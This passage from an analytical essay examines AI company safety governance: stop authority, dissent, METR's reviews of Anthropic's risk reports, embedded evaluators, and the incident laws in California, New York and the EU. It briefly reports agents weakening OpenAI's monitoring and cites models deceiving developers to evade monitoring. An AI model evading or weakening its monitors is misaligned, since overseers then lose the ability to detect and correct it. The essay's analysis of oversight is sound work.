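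Both companies have published more about the work they stopped than about who has the authority to stop it. On the carriers, the most junior sailor on deck could halt flying. Rosenbacke and colleagues give a similar example from Toyota, where any worker can stop the production line by pulling a cord and nobody may punish them for it. They want each AI company to name the person who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent. They also want the company to say when the arrangement began, publish figures that an outsider can check, and show that someone has used or tested this authority. Anthropic's February decision shows that somebody there can stop a training run, but the company's account doesn't reveal who did, or whether a junior researcher could have done it over a manager's objection.

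### Protecting people who object

At Morton Thiokol, engineers argued against the *Challenger* launch, lost, and then went quiet. Barkett and colleagues want a company to write down each safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to ship. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the challenge should come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the answer. Outsiders would learn that someone had objected and what happened next, but not the objector's name.

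People at AI companies dissent in public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's senior safety researchers, stayed but said publicly that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, which is criticism few industries would tolerate from a senior employee.

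But staff can be free to object and still have no influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is probably the most useful number an AI company could publish. If staff raise 200 objections in a year and no decision changes, either all the decisions were excellent or the objections were ignored. A company could inflate the figure by recording trivial changes, so someone outside the company would have to read a sample of the cases.

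### Low risk, for a reason that won't last

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

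They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The Davis-Besse reactor survived a stuck valve in 1977 while running at low power, but this did not prove that its operators could handle the same fault at full power. Limited capability protects the public from an AI model much as low power protected the reactor, and AI companies are working hard to make their models more capable, which would remove that protection.

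The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it removed nothing. But METR reached a similar conclusion about another danger, that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose track of it. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a much closer look at the company, agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

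An early warning is useful only if the company can recognize it. If METR is right that the company may have missed this one, the warning may not have worked, which is a more serious problem than a weak argument in a report.

### Evaluators who can't stop anything

METR could look more closely because Anthropic had begun to let evaluators work inside the company. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants trusted outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions because it can't publish safety-relevant information that would help criminals or competitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements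 in mid-November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

| Evaluator | Can the company block or delay a report? | Can it remove material? | Can the evaluator stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | It has no veto | Yes, within set categories, and Anthropic decides what falls in them | No |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Their rights to publish are more limited than METR's | Terms vary | No |
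| The four groups at OpenAI | It can request a delay | Yes, if the information is confidential | No |
| A bank supervisor | The bank has no veto | The supervisor decides | Yes, for example by freezing a product |

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that using AI for research accounted for most of the speedup.

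White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, declined on December 4 to give the full report to a UK House of Commons committee that had asked about the redactions. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Anthropic's reason is fair, since details of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors do the same. But it could also share those details with a regulator or a parliamentary committee, which can often read secrets without publishing them. An evaluator whose best evidence nobody else can see is asking the public to trust it, as the company was before the evaluation.

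Another weakness is that Anthropic itself pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it from the inside. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. It has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support these evaluators.

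Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison fails on the important points. A bank can't stop its supervisor's pay after a disagreement. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps known in advance, and can finally take action such as blocking a dividend. An evaluator with a desk at the company and a right to publish is closer to an auditor. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had said who outside the company can stop anything it does.

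Stop authority is useless if nobody dares to use it. Swiss regulators had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but they never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Still, an evaluator with stop authority might have helped in the OpenAI accident. The on-call staff in June worked for the company running the test, and someone who received the same alert but had no stake in the result might have decided differently.

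### Drift, or somebody's decision?

Perrow blamed executives who knew the danger, while Vaughan described competent people who had stopped seeing it. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 extend this disagreement to AI companies. Barkett and colleagues follow Vaughan in arguing that the companies are drifting toward failure without anyone intending it. Rosenbacke and colleagues are closer to Perrow because they want to know who gave approval, but they blame the pressure that companies, investors and countries put on one another more than any individual's character.

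Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false comfort from past success, information that doesn't reach the people who need it, and weakening outside oversight. The 2026 cases support at least two of these. Anthropic's reviewers couldn't keep up with its environments, which looks like pressure to produce. At OpenAI, what the responders learned in June didn't reach the leaders who needed it in July.

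Barkett and colleagues compare weak oversight of AI with that of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, which killed 346 people in total. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and managers at the agency had overruled its engineers' concerns. AI companies likewise write the policies that are supposed to restrain them, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

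Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a major weakness in the evidence for drift. Safety researchers resign and companies revise their policies both when standards are slipping and when an organization is learning. They propose telling the two apart by looking at the policy changes, which would follow new safety findings if a company is learning. If its standards are slipping, the changes would follow what competitors do and make the wording more permissive.

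On this test, Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision looks like slipping, because the company justified dropping its promise to pause mainly by pointing to its competitors. But executives made the decision openly and gave their reasons, which doesn't fit very well with an explanation in which people stop noticing a danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues' question about who said yes is more useful for a decision like this one.

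The remedies also seem to conflict. Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules and accountability would be enough, because people who are drifting follow the rules and believe that all is well. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person accountable for every important decision. Naming someone might not have stopped NASA's managers, who were sincere. But the proposed record would also include the objection and a written answer to it, prepared before the decision, and even a sincere person finds it harder to write down why a warning is wrong than to leave it out.

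Naming people also has a drawback. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore judge a decision by whether it was reasonable at the time, not by how it turned out. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. The signers included computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They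 ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

Amodei had answered a similar charge in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin's complaints included the February policy, about $500 billion in deals for computing power, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei agreed that Anthropic had made mistakes, including in its letter to Congress, but defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He listed choices that had lost the company money or political favor, such as supporting California's AI safety law, keeping strong safeguards against biological weapons, and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. He argued that a company can raise the industry's standards only if it is among the leaders.

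His list is good evidence that Anthropic's executives will give something up for safety, and that they don't much resemble the executives Perrow had in mind. The list doesn't answer the complaint about the withdrawn promise, because every item on it was the company's own choice. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate, and that a company can be the best available without being good enough. That seems more accurate than either the statement's slogan or Amodei's defense.

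### What the law requires

Three laws now give the largest AI developers duties that they can't drop by revising their own policies. One of them, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law forbids retaliation against employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. The fine is up to $1 million per violation.

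New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

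A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in California's maximum fine in about ten minutes, while the European fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $1.5 billion. Only the European fine is large enough to change a decision about an important model. Perrow might have wanted executives who ignored warnings to pay personally, but all three laws aim their fines at companies.

California's definition of an incident also leaves out most near misses. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. If no one is hurt, an event generally counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring might conceivably qualify, but the Medicare breach and the false police tip probably don't. A high-reliability organization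 would want to hear about such cases because they come before a disaster.

The European law comes closest to giving an outsider the authority to order a stop. The Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. But the law largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission couldn't have stopped the test at OpenAI. Many of the 2026 incidents happened during tests.

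### Will the practices become a ritual?

A skeptic could accept all these practices and still expect them to turn into paperwork, as they did in many hospitals. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a long line of research on organizations that set up committees and policies to look respectable without changing how they work. Barkett and colleagues warn that a company can complete every safety process and still have a catastrophe. AI companies seem especially prone to this, since much of their safety work consists of long reports. Anthropic's August risk report was 186 pages long, but METR found that its case rested mostly on what the models couldn't do.

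Ritual is also more likely in research than in flying or nursing. A pilot who sees something unexpected has usually found a problem, but AI researchers see unexpected results every day and often hope for them. If every surprise stopped the work, people would soon learn to dismiss surprises, as some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings.

A company can find out whether a check has become a formality by planting faults. If it hides 50 flawed training environments among those its reviewers are examining and they approve 15, it learns that they miss about 30 percent of flaws like these, even if all their forms are complete. It can also find out whether the authority to stop a test works in practice by staging an alarm at three in the morning and timing how long the test keeps running.

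A short list of forbidden events that require work to stop is more likely to last than a general instruction to be alert. The list might include an agent reaching a real outside system, changing its own monitoring, or using a password that nobody gave it. Researchers wouldn't hope to find events like these, and software can detect many of them without anyone having to judge whether the model meant harm.
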